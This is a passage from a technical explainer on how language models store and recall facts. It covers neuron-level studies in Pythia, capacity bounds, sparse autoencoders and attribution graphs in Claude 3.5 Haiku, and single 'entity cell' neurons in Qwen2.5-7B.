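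One neuron can do this. If the inputs for "Michael" and "Jordan" are each 1 when the name is present and 0 otherwise, a neuron that computes ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1) is active only when both names are present. A model could have one such neuron for each athlete, but that would take many neurons. The third post, again from Google DeepMind, tests a version called single-step detokenization, in which athletes share neurons. Each neuron detects several athletes directly from the name tokens and adds all the model's stored facts about them to the stream. A neuron for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to Tim Jordan, but each athlete has many neurons with different errors, so the errors would tend to cancel.

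If this is right, the five MLPs should work without using each other's results. The researchers tested this by replacing what one MLP passed to another with its average over athletes. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they replaced what the layer 2 MLP passed to the others. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because that MLP might just transform every name in a fixed way that the later MLPs rely on.

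If some neurons supplied every fact about an athlete at once, the same neurons should matter for each of those facts. The researchers tested this with nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall. They replaced neurons' activations with their averages, one neuron at a time, and measured the effect on each fact. For nearly every pair of facts, the correlation between neurons' effects was very low. It was moderate for the year the NBA drafted him and a year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years. This is good evidence against such neurons for Jordan, but it covers only one person, and changing one neuron at a time can miss a neuron's role if other neurons compensate for the change.

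A third test asked whether the neurons that pass the sport to the attention head recognise the combination of names themselves. The researchers measured how far a neuron's response to the combination exceeds its responses to the separate names:

Excess = (Michael Jordan) − (other first names with Jordan) − (Michael with other surnames) + (neither name)

Each bracket is the average activation for names of that kind. A neuron that requires both names gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and one that adds up the evidence gives 0. The researchers compared this excess before and after each neuron's activation function to tell whether the neuron had detected the combination itself or received it from an earlier layer. For the median athlete, these neurons' activation functions accounted for only about 23 per cent of the total effect. Much of the recognition therefore seems to happen earlier, though the researchers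 caution that the calculation involved many subjective choices.

The other explanation, hash and lookup, has two steps. Early MLPs scramble each name into a vector unlike that of any other name, so that Michael Jordan no longer resembles Michael Smith. Later MLPs then match these vectors to facts. If the first step only scrambled names, it would treat famous and invented names the same way, and a probe trained on its output would do no better than chance.

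Neither prediction held. Probes trained on the summed name tokens already got about 50 per cent right, and accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger increase between layers 4 and 5. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones, even in layer 1.

The MLPs do scramble names to some extent. Most of them scored 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 0 means that the outputs for the real and swapped names still add up to the same total, and 1 means that the swapped names are no closer to the real ones than random names are. With their weights randomly shuffled, they scored only 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers therefore think that hash and lookup may be partly true, but they found this weaker version extremely hard to test. For instance, after they removed from each athlete's vector everything in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors, one neuron's output still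 distinguished baseball players from the rest slightly better than chance. This seemed to show that the neuron used information specific to each athlete, until they realised that some shared information about baseball could survive the removal.

### A neuron for baseball

That neuron, number 6045 in layer 5, was the clearest single neuron they found. It is more active for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete 89 per cent of the time. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, so the typical probability of "baseball" fell from about 85 to 75 per cent. Setting the neuron to zero lowered that probability to about 57 per cent.

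This is a large effect for one neuron, but it applies to a whole class of athletes, so the neuron is not selective for any one of them. Neuron B in the toy network is much the same.

The neuron also activates on text that isn't about baseball. On Wikipedia text, it activated on "External" in the heading "External Links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping". The researchers didn't investigate these cases in detail, but they think the neuron is probably polysemantic.

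### Why the researchers stopped

In the fourth post, Google DeepMind researchers argue that memorising arbitrary facts may leave little to interpret. A network that recognises images can use intermediate features such as edges, because edges also help with images it has never seen. If knowing one athlete's sport doesn't help with another's, there are no useful general features like these to find between the name and the sport.

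A neuron can always be described exactly as a lookup table that lists its activation for every athlete, perhaps 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. The network adds up many such tables so that the right sport usually gets the highest total. But this description explains no more than the original list of athletes and their sports. The researchers also trained toy networks to map pairs of whole numbers to random labels, which gave them full control over the data, and found these networks no easier to interpret.

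The argument explains why the steps of a lookup might be meaningless to someone studying the model, but it doesn't show how many neurons each fact needs. A table with one neuron per athlete would also be pure memorisation, and it would be easy to interpret. The evidence against such a table in Pythia comes from the experiments, in which the researchers could not trace the lookup to specific neurons or even a single layer.

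That evidence also has gaps. Fifteen hundred facts are few compared with 50,000 neurons, and Nanda and colleagues guess that the model knows more than 50,000 facts. A neuron that looks meaningless for sports may therefore have a recognisable role in other topics. The researchers also tested only two detailed explanations and acknowledge that many others remain untested.

They recommend treating the early MLPs as a black box that turns a name into a vector that encodes many facts, and studying how later layers use that vector. A commenter, Roger Dearnaley, suggested retraining the five MLPs to change one athlete's sport and seeing which weights changed. Nanda replied that this can't distinguish correcting the old fact from adding a stronger one in another layer, a problem ROME also has. In a later review, he described the results as "fairly negative" but still a useful reason to try other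 approaches.

### More facts than neurons

Like BERT, larger models probably have too few neurons for each fact to have its own. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on controlled sets of facts and measured how much information the models could store. The limit was about 2 bits per weight, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Rounding the weights to 8 bits each didn't lower this limit. A model with 7 billion weights could therefore store about 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

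Storing a fact with M equally likely answers takes log₂ M bits, which is 1.6 bits for three sports and 10 bits for about 1,000 cities. The table below uses a deliberately high estimate of 100 bits per fact, which leaves room for storing names as well.

| Model | Weights | Capacity at 2 bits per weight | Facts at 100 bits each | MLP neurons | Facts per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.8 billion | 5.6 billion bits | 56 million | About 330,000 | About 170 |
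| Llama-7B | 7 billion | 14 billion bits | 140 million | 352,256 | About 400 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 350 billion bits | 3.5 billion | 4.7 million | About 740 |

A neuron can serve so many facts because it has thousands of weights. In GPT-3, a neuron's detecting and writing vectors have 12,288 entries each. At 2 bits per weight, the two vectors can hold about 49,000 bits, enough for about 490 facts at 100 bits each.

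These are upper limits, and a model trained on ordinary text will store fewer facts because its weights also have to handle grammar and everything else. The exact limits are also uncertain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per weight, and other work in which the number of memorised facts also depended on how long training lasted. But the argument holds even if the true numbers are much lower. If facts took up only 1 per cent of the capacity in the table, Llama-7B would still store 1.4 million of them, or four per neuron. If each fact needed about four neurons, as Dai and colleagues reported for BERT, the average neuron would help store 16 facts.

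So if every fact depends on at least one MLP neuron, many neurons must serve several facts, and each fact can't have its own separate set. Each fact could still have a dominant neuron, since one neuron can dominate many facts, as neuron 1 dominates Jordan while also serving Dalton. A model could also reserve neurons for its most common facts, since giving 1,000 facts a neuron each would use only 0.3 per cent of the neurons in Llama-7B. The capacity also includes the weights in attention and the word vectors, so the comparison can't show that the facts are in the MLPs.

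### Storing many facts in the same weights

The theory of associative memory explains how the same weights can store many facts without mixing them up. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, start with a single matrix that links N subjects to N different answers. Each subject has a random vector e of length 1 with d entries, and each answer has a random vector u of the same kind. The matrix is a sum with one term for each association:

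W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_N e_Nᵀ

To look up the answer for the first subject, the network multiplies W by e₁:

We₁ = u₁(e₁·e₁) + u₂(e₂·e₁) + … + u_N(e_N·e₁)

Since e₁·e₁ is 1, the first term is the right answer, and the other terms are interference. Comparing the result with the vector for a wrong answer gives a score that is the sum of about N small products. Each product is typically about 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d in size, with a random sign. The random signs mostly cancel, so the total is about √N/d. The right answer scores about 1, so recall works as long as √N/d is well below 1, which means N is well below d².

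The matrix has d² weights, so the number of associations it can hold is nearly proportional to its number of weights. Nichani and colleagues prove this up to logarithmic factors, which arise because the right answer has to score higher than every wrong one. With d = 1,000 and 10,000 associations, the typical interference is 0.1, and the highest-scoring wrong answer would score about 0.4. If the subjects' vectors were all at right angles to each other, there would be no interference, but only 1,000 would fit.

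In this scheme, every weight contains a small part of every association. The same is true of the MLP construction, where the detecting vectors are random and each neuron's writing vector is a weighted mixture of the answers to all the facts. The MLP's capacity is nearly proportional to its number of weights.

Their main result concerns a one-layer transformer that must answer a question from a prompt containing a subject and a relation among irrelevant words. The researchers prove that some set of weights answers every question correctly if either the MLP or the attention step has as many weights as there are facts, again up to logarithmic factors. Attention can therefore store facts too in this model.

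The proof assumes that the word vectors are random and fixed, that each question has one answer, and that no two relations share an answer. Birthplaces and capitals, for example, would break the last assumption. Attention must also be large enough to pick out the subject and the relation. Most importantly, the proof shows that such weights exist, but not that training a large model would find them.

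Facts can also have their own neurons if the model is large enough. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) constructs an MLP with three neurons for every subject-answer pair. One produces the answer from the subject and relation, another the relation from the subject and answer, and the third the subject from the answer and relation, so the memory also handles reversed questions. But this design needs 3 million neurons for 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers, and it requires all word vectors to be at right angles to each other. The researchers chose it to simplify their proofs and note that shared storage needs far fewer weights.

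### Facts in the vectors for names

Nichani and colleagues hold the word vectors fixed, but real models learn them in training. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model that learns its word vectors can store the facts in the subjects' vectors. In the paper's construction, each subject's vector has one block of entries for each relation, which contains a code for the answer. For example, Dublin's code would be in the capital block of Ireland's vector. The MLP only selects the block for the relation in the question.

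For N subjects and R relations, this needs vectors with about R log N entries and an MLP with width proportional to R log N. Doubling the number of subjects adds a fixed amount to the length of the vectors, instead of doubling the size of the MLP. The total number of weights is about the same as before, because each subject needs its own vector. The proof assumes a one-layer transformer, a single token for each subject, and relations that give every subject a different answer from a shared set.

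To see whether training finds this solution, the researchers trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, models with learned vectors recalled all 65,536 facts once the vectors had 128 entries, while models with fixed random vectors needed 512. Each fact is a choice among 4,096 answers, or 12 bits, so storing all the facts in the 128-entry vectors would take about 1.5 bits per entry. The logarithm in the theorem therefore doesn't remove the limit on capacity.

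They also froze a trained model, invented new facts, and wrote the corresponding answers into the subjects' vectors without further training. The unchanged MLP then gave the new answers with substantial accuracy. This directly shows that an MLP can be necessary for recalling facts it doesn't store.

The evidence from large language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on three Llama and Qwen models to predict the answer's output vector from the vector at the end of the subject's name. On facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, the vocabulary word closest to the prediction was correct 53 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. But reading an answer from a vector doesn't show that the model uses it, and the researchers acknowledge that their findings for these models are only correlations.

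The probes also worked best about three-quarters of the way through the network, not on the initial word vectors. Training can't store the sport of an athlete like Michael Jordan in a single word vector, because many other people are named "Michael" or "Jordan". The model has to use the weights of its early layers to build a vector for him from the two tokens. In Pythia, finding where the fact is stored therefore still depends on understanding the five MLPs that Nanda and colleagues couldn't explain.

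## Learned features as the unit instead of neurons

The lookup of athletes' sports in Pythia may look scattered because neurons are the wrong unit to study. In the example with three athletes and two neurons, neither neuron was specific to Andy Dalton, but he still had his own pattern, (0.7, 0.7). If a model uses patterns like this, a single pattern could represent a fact even though the fact is spread over many neurons. To find these patterns, researchers train a second network on the model's activations.

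### How a second network finds patterns

A sparse autoencoder takes one of the model's vectors, x, and tries to reproduce it from a long list of learned units while using only a few of them at a time. Researchers call these units features, in the hope that each one matches a single property of the text. Like a neuron, a feature has a detecting vector, which determines its activation a, and a writing vector d. With a constant left out, the reproduction is

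x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Training adjusts the features to make the following sum as small as possible, on average over a large body of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the reproduction error, the second penalizes using many features, and λ sets the balance between them.

In the example with the athletes, an autoencoder could use the three patterns as its detecting and writing vectors and treat any reading below 0.8 as zero. A text about Dalton gives readings of 0.7 for Jordan, 0.7 for Ruth and 0.98 for Dalton, so only Dalton's feature is active. The reproduction is 0.98 × (0.7, 0.7), or about (0.69, 0.69), which is close to the original. The autoencoder has therefore found three features in two neurons. It fails on a text about both Jordan and Ruth, because all three features become active and the reproduction is nearly twice as large as it should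 be.

A transcoder has a similar form but predicts an MLP's output vector from its input vector. The transcoder is itself an MLP, usually with many more neurons than the original but only a few active at once, and its neurons are the features.

The model computes its neurons' activations every time it runs, but learned features come from a separately trained autoencoder that the model doesn't need. Researchers also choose how many features to learn, whereas the number of neurons is fixed. A feature is therefore an estimate of a pattern in the model, and that estimate can be inaccurate.

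### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that indicate whether a model can recall anything about a name. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, about nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest.

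For each feature, they measured how often it was active at the last token of known names and of unknown ones, then picked the features with a large difference in all four categories. In the smaller model, one of these is active on "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men". Another is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown names first appeared around layer 9.

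To test what the features do, the researchers added a feature's writing vector to the residual stream of the chat version of the model, multiplied by a number α:

x ← x + αd

Increasing the feature for unknown names made the smaller model decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Increasing the feature for known names reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent details about a made-up player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

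The added vector was about twice as long as the residual-stream vector, so this was a very large change. A gentler test changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the direction for unknown names. Refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence that the model uses this direction when it declines to answer.

The features also affect recall. Some attention heads in the upper layers extract attributes from a name, as in the three-stage account of Geva and colleagues. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attend more to known names, and that increasing the feature for unknown names reduced this attention even when the model knew the name.

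These features are not a store of facts. The same feature is active for both Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine", so it can't hold what is specific to either. It resembles the squelch circuit in some radios, which mutes the loudspeaker when there is no signal but contains none of the programme.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Features linked to declining a question are active by default, and features for known names and answers suppress them. The researchers activated the features for known answers while asking which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model doesn't recognise. The model then named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. So these features can make the model answer, but they don't supply the answer. (The reverse test was less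 successful, since activating the features for unknown names didn't make Haiku decline the same question about Michael Jordan.)

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a prompt that combines two facts. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or by using a memorised direct association between Dallas and Austin.

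To find out, they used a method from a companion paper. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The one for Haiku has 30 million features. For a given prompt, they put the features in place of the MLPs, keep the attention patterns from the original run, and add an error term for everything the features miss. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The contribution of an earlier feature is

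link = (its activation) × (the weight between the two features)

The result is an attribution graph, a map of which features contributed to the answer and through which links. It is too large to read, so the researchers remove the features and links with little influence and group the remaining features by hand.

In the graph for Dallas, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. Both groups activate features that promote "Austin". A path that bypasses the Texas features also contributes.

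The graph describes the transcoder, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. Inhibiting the Dallas features made the Texas features less active and led the model to name other state capitals. Inhibiting the features that promote capitals made it give answers that weren't capitals. The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The swaps that needed stronger activation were to places that aren't US states.

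This is strong evidence that Haiku represents the state on the way to the answer and that later steps use it, but weaker evidence about where the facts are stored. In the toy network from the first section, the first number in the stream represents the country. Changing it from 1 to −1 in the Ireland question turns off neuron A and turns on neuron C, and the answer becomes Paris with 61 per cent probability. This looks just like the swap in Haiku, even though the facts about capitals are in the neurons that take the number as input, not in the number itself.

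The swap would also have worked if the pattern for California already contained a code for Sacramento. Ravfogel and colleagues built a network like this, where a subject's vector holds the answers and the MLP only selects one. In either case, earlier weights must have produced the pattern for Texas from the word "Dallas", so the fact that Dallas is in Texas is stored in those weights, not in the pattern.

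A feature for an entity or an answer therefore shows that the model represents it during the computation. In an attribution graph, a fact such as (Texas, capital, Austin) corresponds more closely to a link than to a feature. To test whether the fact is stored in the weights behind that link, researchers would have to change those weights, ask for the capital of Texas in several other ways, and check that the model's answers to other questions about Texas stayed the same. The Dallas experiments did not test this because they changed only activations.

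Recalling a single fact also involves many features. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a smaller, 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Features for "plays" and "sport" promote sports in general, much as neuron B promotes capitals. Features for the name activate others for basketball, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football". The features for the name include one in layer 1 that responds to the pair "Michael Jordan", several that respond to "Michael", some for other celebrities, and one that is more active for the word "synergy" than for Jordan. The transcoder's unit for his full name was therefore only one of several that contributed information about him.

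### How closely the features match the model

Everything the features miss is outside the explanation, and this is a sizeable part. Ameisen and colleagues report these figures for their largest transcoders.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | About 11.5% | 21.7% |

When they replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with features and left out the error terms, its most likely next word matched the original model's only half the time. They tested only words that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so including easier words would raise the figure. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

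A transcoder can also reproduce an MLP's output by a different computation. Ameisen and colleagues tested the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen features. With a cross-layer transcoder, that path collapsed into features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but someone trying to locate a fact would get a different layer from each type of transcoder. When the researchers made the same perturbation to the model and to a version with transcoders in place of its MLPs, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged more in later layers.

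Using more features reduces the reconstruction error but causes a problem called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. In a related problem called feature absorption, specific features take over part of a general one, so a feature for US cities can end up excluding New York and Los Angeles.

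The number of features for a fact therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary, which is the list of features. For the same model, a small dictionary might have one feature for Texas, while a larger one has several for Texas in different contexts. The count of four neurons per fact in the 2021 experiment also depended on the researchers' settings, but those settings didn't change the neurons themselves.

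### The same behaviour in plain neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers turned to learned features too soon. They compared features and neurons on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does", not "do".

They kept only the highest-scoring units, set all the others to their average activation, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

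Faithfulness = (preference with the kept units − preference with every unit averaged) / (normal preference − preference with every unit averaged)

A score of 1 means the kept units are enough to reproduce the preference. The researchers also averaged the kept units and left the others alone, to check that the preference disappeared.

Two choices made neurons look much better than in earlier comparisons. The first was to use the activations of the MLP's hidden units, which are what this dispute means by neurons. This gave circuits about 100 times smaller than using the entries of the MLP's output vector, as some earlier studies had done. The second was to score units with RelP, which treats attention patterns and other nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits, but with RelP the difference disappeared.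 About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect scores on both tests, and the number of features needed was not noticeably smaller.

That is about 0.04 per cent of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons, and possibly less, since Arora and colleagues count a neuron once for each token where it matters. The comparison favours features in one respect, because an autoencoder's whole error term could count as a single unit. But the autoencoders were fairly small, with 32,768 features per layer, so larger ones might do better.

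Ameisen and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, that features explain a model substantially better than neurons. However, their comparison zeroed every neuron below a certain activation, even though a weakly active neuron can still matter. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues report no results from running their own tracing method on neurons instead of features. The two studies also used different measures. Ameisen and colleagues' tests included how well a description of a unit fits its activity, while the agreement test only counts units, so 200 neurons would pass it even if nobody understood them.

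Researchers can also train models so that their neurons are easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models in which most weights are forced to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. In these models, the circuits for simple tasks often contain neurons that match natural concepts, but making the weights sparser also makes the models less capable.

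For the question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into groups like those in Haiku. The number of neurons is hard to compare with the number of features because the counts depend on where researchers stop pruning. One of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, for an acronym, had 236 nodes with light pruning and 55 with their default setting. Both methods can therefore leave a couple of hundred units before anyone selects the interesting ones.

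The neurons have broader roles than the names of their groups suggest. Of the two in the Dallas group, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the three that promote "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'". Still, they influence the answer as expected. Suppressing the two neurons in the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states.

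The researchers also tested one neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, on 50 questions of this kind. They could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases by changing only this neuron's activation, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". That is a large effect for a single neuron, but it occurs across many states, so the neuron isn't selective for any one capital.

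## Single neurons that stand for people and places

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (April 2026), Itay Yona, Dan Barzilay, Michael Karasik and Mor Geva looked for "entity cells", MLP neurons that are each tied to one person, place or thing. This is a narrower role than that of Llama's neuron 8079. They found the clearest cases in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Changing one neuron in that model made it much worse at recalling facts about Barack Obama but hardly affected its recall of facts about Donald Trump. This is the strongest recent evidence that a single neuron can matter for a single subject, though a subject is only part of a fact, which also has a relation and an object.

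In neuroscience, a grandmother cell is a hypothetical brain cell that represents one particular person. The idea began as a joke in a 1969 lecture at MIT, when Jerome Lettvin told a story about a surgeon who cures a patient's trouble with his mother by destroying the brain cells that represent her, and who then goes looking for grandmother cells. The surgeon deletes one cell in Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025), but several thousand in Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*. If several thousand cells represent the mother, deleting one would achieve very little. In 2005, researchers recording from patients' brains found cells that responded to photographs of a particular celebrity, such as Halle Berry, and to her written name. They didn't claim to have found grandmother cells, because other cells might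 respond to her too, and the same cell might respond to people they hadn't shown. In a language model, by contrast, researchers can record every neuron and switch any of them on or off.

### Choosing one neuron for each name

Yona and colleagues took 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata. The entities were 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 other things, mostly films and television series. For each entity, they ran the model on prompts that kept the name but varied the attribute, such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama", and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name.

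Some neurons are always more active than others, so the researchers first put all activations on a common scale. If a is a neuron's activation on a prompt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its activation on 399 general prompts, then

z = (a − μ) / σ

The neuron's stability score for the entity is

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where the mean and standard deviation are now taken over the prompts about the entity. (A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) The neuron with the highest score is the entity's candidate cell.

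The score is higher for neurons that respond strongly and consistently. A neuron with z values of 12 and 8 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so it scores 50. A neuron with z values of 6.1 and 5.9 responds more weakly, but it scores 360 because its mean is 6 and its standard deviation is only 0.1.

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and about 530,000 MLP neurons. The top neuron is in layers 0 to 5 for 198 of the 200 entities, and in layer 1 or 2 for 121 of them. Obama's is neuron 10941 in layer 2, and the one for Paris is neuron 231 in layer 1. The top neurons for the other two entities, "Power" and "Saw", are in layers 22 and 27.

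The researchers stress that the model's architecture doesn't force this concentration, but the score may encourage it. In the first few layers, attention has moved little information from "origin" or "role" to the position of "Obama", so activations there vary little between prompts, which makes the score's denominator small. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same score gave broader and deeper distributions in models from other families.

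A second worry is that the researchers used only two prompts per entity. Among half a million neurons, some will have nearly equal activations on two prompts by coincidence. If coincidence determined which neuron ranked first, a slightly different model should produce different results. But when the researchers repeated the search on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version trained to follow requests, the same neuron ranked first for 190 of the 200 entities. So coincidence probably isn't the main reason for the results, although running the search with two other attributes would be a more direct check.

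The score also doesn't test whether a neuron is selective. Its baseline comes from the last token of general prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and this token is usually not a name. A neuron that responded equally to every famous name could therefore score high for all of them. The search returned 197 different neurons for the 200 entities, so this rarely happened. But the top neuron for Obama could still be active for other people, and only experiments on the neuron itself can show whether it matters for them.

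### Suppressing the Obama neuron

In the first of these experiments, Yona and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3 in 20 steps. They measured recall on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is the model's normal performance and 0 is its performance when an unfamiliar name replaces the real one. With the Obama neuron at −3 times its normal activation, recall of facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while recall of facts about Trump fell only to 0.996.

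If the model normally gives the right answer a probability of 50 per cent, and 0.5 per cent when the name is unfamiliar, a score of 0.123 corresponds to a probability of about 0.9 per cent. The model has lost nearly all the benefit of having Obama's name in the prompt, but it still continues the prompt fluently.

Trump is a reasonable comparison because he and Obama held the same office and many of the same words appear near both names. This makes the test harder to pass than the 2021 experiment's comparison with unrelated facts. Michelle Obama would be an even harder comparison because her name also ends in "Obama".

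The researchers then applied the test to all 200 neurons. A neuron passed if suppressing it substantially reduced recall for its own entity without destabilising the model. The 131 that passed included 26 of the 48 neurons for people and 56 of the 82 for places. None of the 16 neurons in layer 0 passed, so a neuron can respond steadily to a name without having much influence on what the model recalls.

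Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 makes it subtract three times what it normally adds, whereas setting it to zero only removes its contribution. In the toy network from the first section, suppose an earlier neuron E responds to "Ireland" and writes the 1 that marks the text as being about Ireland. Setting E to zero leaves Dublin and Paris tied at 30 per cent each. Multiplying its activation by −3 changes that 1 to −3. Since −1 stands for France, the network now answers as if the question were about France, giving Paris 92 per cent and Dublin less than 2. An experimenter who saw only this result would overestimate how much the network depends on E.

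The same procedure can exaggerate a neuron's share of the work. Suppose several components write the same information about Obama, and one neuron contributes a share s of the total. After multiplication by −3, what remains of the total is

(1 − s) − 3s = 1 − 4s

If a neuron supplies only a quarter of the information, multiplying it by −3 could cancel all of the information, whereas setting it to zero would leave three-quarters. The researchers describe the result as evidence that the neuron is necessary, but the figure for −3 can't establish this. Recall near a multiplier of 0, which their series of steps passes through, better measures what the model loses without the neuron.

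This objection applies less to the selectivity result. If the Obama neuron is almost inactive on a prompt about Trump, multiplying its activation by −3 changes little, and the near-perfect score for Trump suggests that this happened.

### Activating one neuron in place of a name

The second experiment tests sufficiency. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a PopQA question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", so that the question no longer identified anyone. At the position of X, in the layer that contains the chosen neuron, they set the activations to their average over entities. They then changed the chosen neuron alone, setting its activation to

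m + α(v − m)

where m is its average over entities and v is its activation when the real name is in the prompt. At α = 1, the neuron has the activation it would have if the model had read the name. The researchers tried nine values, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 200, and reported the best one for each entity.

They asked two questions about each of the 131 entities that had passed the suppression test. They counted a success if the first token of a right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Even with the real name in place, the model succeeded on only 109 of the 262 questions. The results below are for those 109.

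| What the researchers put at X | Right answer in the top five |
|---|---|
| The average entity | 1.8% |
| The average entity, with the right neuron activated | 63.3% |
| The average entity, with another entity's neuron activated | 1.8% |

The model answered 69 questions correctly with the right neuron and 2 with each control. The questions covered 79 entities. By the researchers' count, a single neuron was enough for 41 of them, and using several of the top-ranked neurons added only one more.

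The difference is large, and the control with another entity's neuron rules out the explanation that any strong activation would work. The researchers acknowledge that choosing α for each entity somewhat inflates the result. But if each of nine attempts had the controls' success rate of 1.8 per cent, at least one would succeed for at most 16.5 per cent of questions, so picking the best attempt can't explain most of the 63.3 per cent.

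The range of strengths is a bigger problem for the claim that these neurons are sufficient in ordinary recall. At α = 200, the neuron is 200 times as far from its average as it would be if the model had read the name. Success at that strength shows that later layers can identify the entity from the neuron's writing vector, but not that the neuron's normal contribution would be enough. The success rate at α = 1 would show whether it is. The experiment does avoid one problem with edits like ROME's, because the researchers used the neuron's own writing vector instead of searching for a direction that would produce the answer.

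The average-entity vector also contributes by putting the model in roughly the state it would be in after reading a name, so the neuron only has to supply what distinguishes Obama from other entities. The researchers describe this as moving the model among existing entity representations rather than building one from scratch.

Some successes might come from word association. If the neuron for Paris just made French names more likely, it could bring the right answer to one question into the top five without retrieving the fact. Asking two questions about the same entity helps to exclude this. But the 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name cover 79 entities, so at most 30 entities had more than one such question, and at least 49 were tested on only one fact.

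### Different names for one entity

If a neuron represents Obama rather than a string of letters, it should respond to him under any name. Yona and colleagues repeated the search with altered names, and most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" again gave neuron 10941. They also found a single neuron for both the acronym and the full name of the FBI, and a single neuron for "Paris" written in several scripts. The Paris result is the most informative because the name in Chinese characters shares no letters with the English one. However, each kind of change has only one example in Qwen2.5-7B, and Obama's neuron was tested only with changes in spelling and phrasing.

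In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues distinguish two problems that names pose for a model: variability, where one entity has many names, and ambiguity, where one name refers to many entities. The tests with altered names concern only variability. The list of 200 includes names that could be used to test ambiguity, such as Georgia, which may be a country or a US state, and the film titles *Up*, *Frozen* and *Seven*. If the Georgia neuron were equally active when the preceding text was about Tbilisi and when it was about Atlanta, it would stand for the word rather than for either place.

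There is some evidence of this in the researchers' full list of neurons. The table below compares pairs of entities whose names overlap.

| Names | Top neuron | Passed the suppression test |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid, Atlético de Madrid | Same | Both |
| Troy, Helen of Troy | Same | Troy only |
| Japan, Empire of Japan | Same | Both |
| Mexico, New Mexico | Different | New Mexico only |
| New York, New York City | Different | New York City only |
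| Muhammad, Muhammad Ali | Different | Neither |

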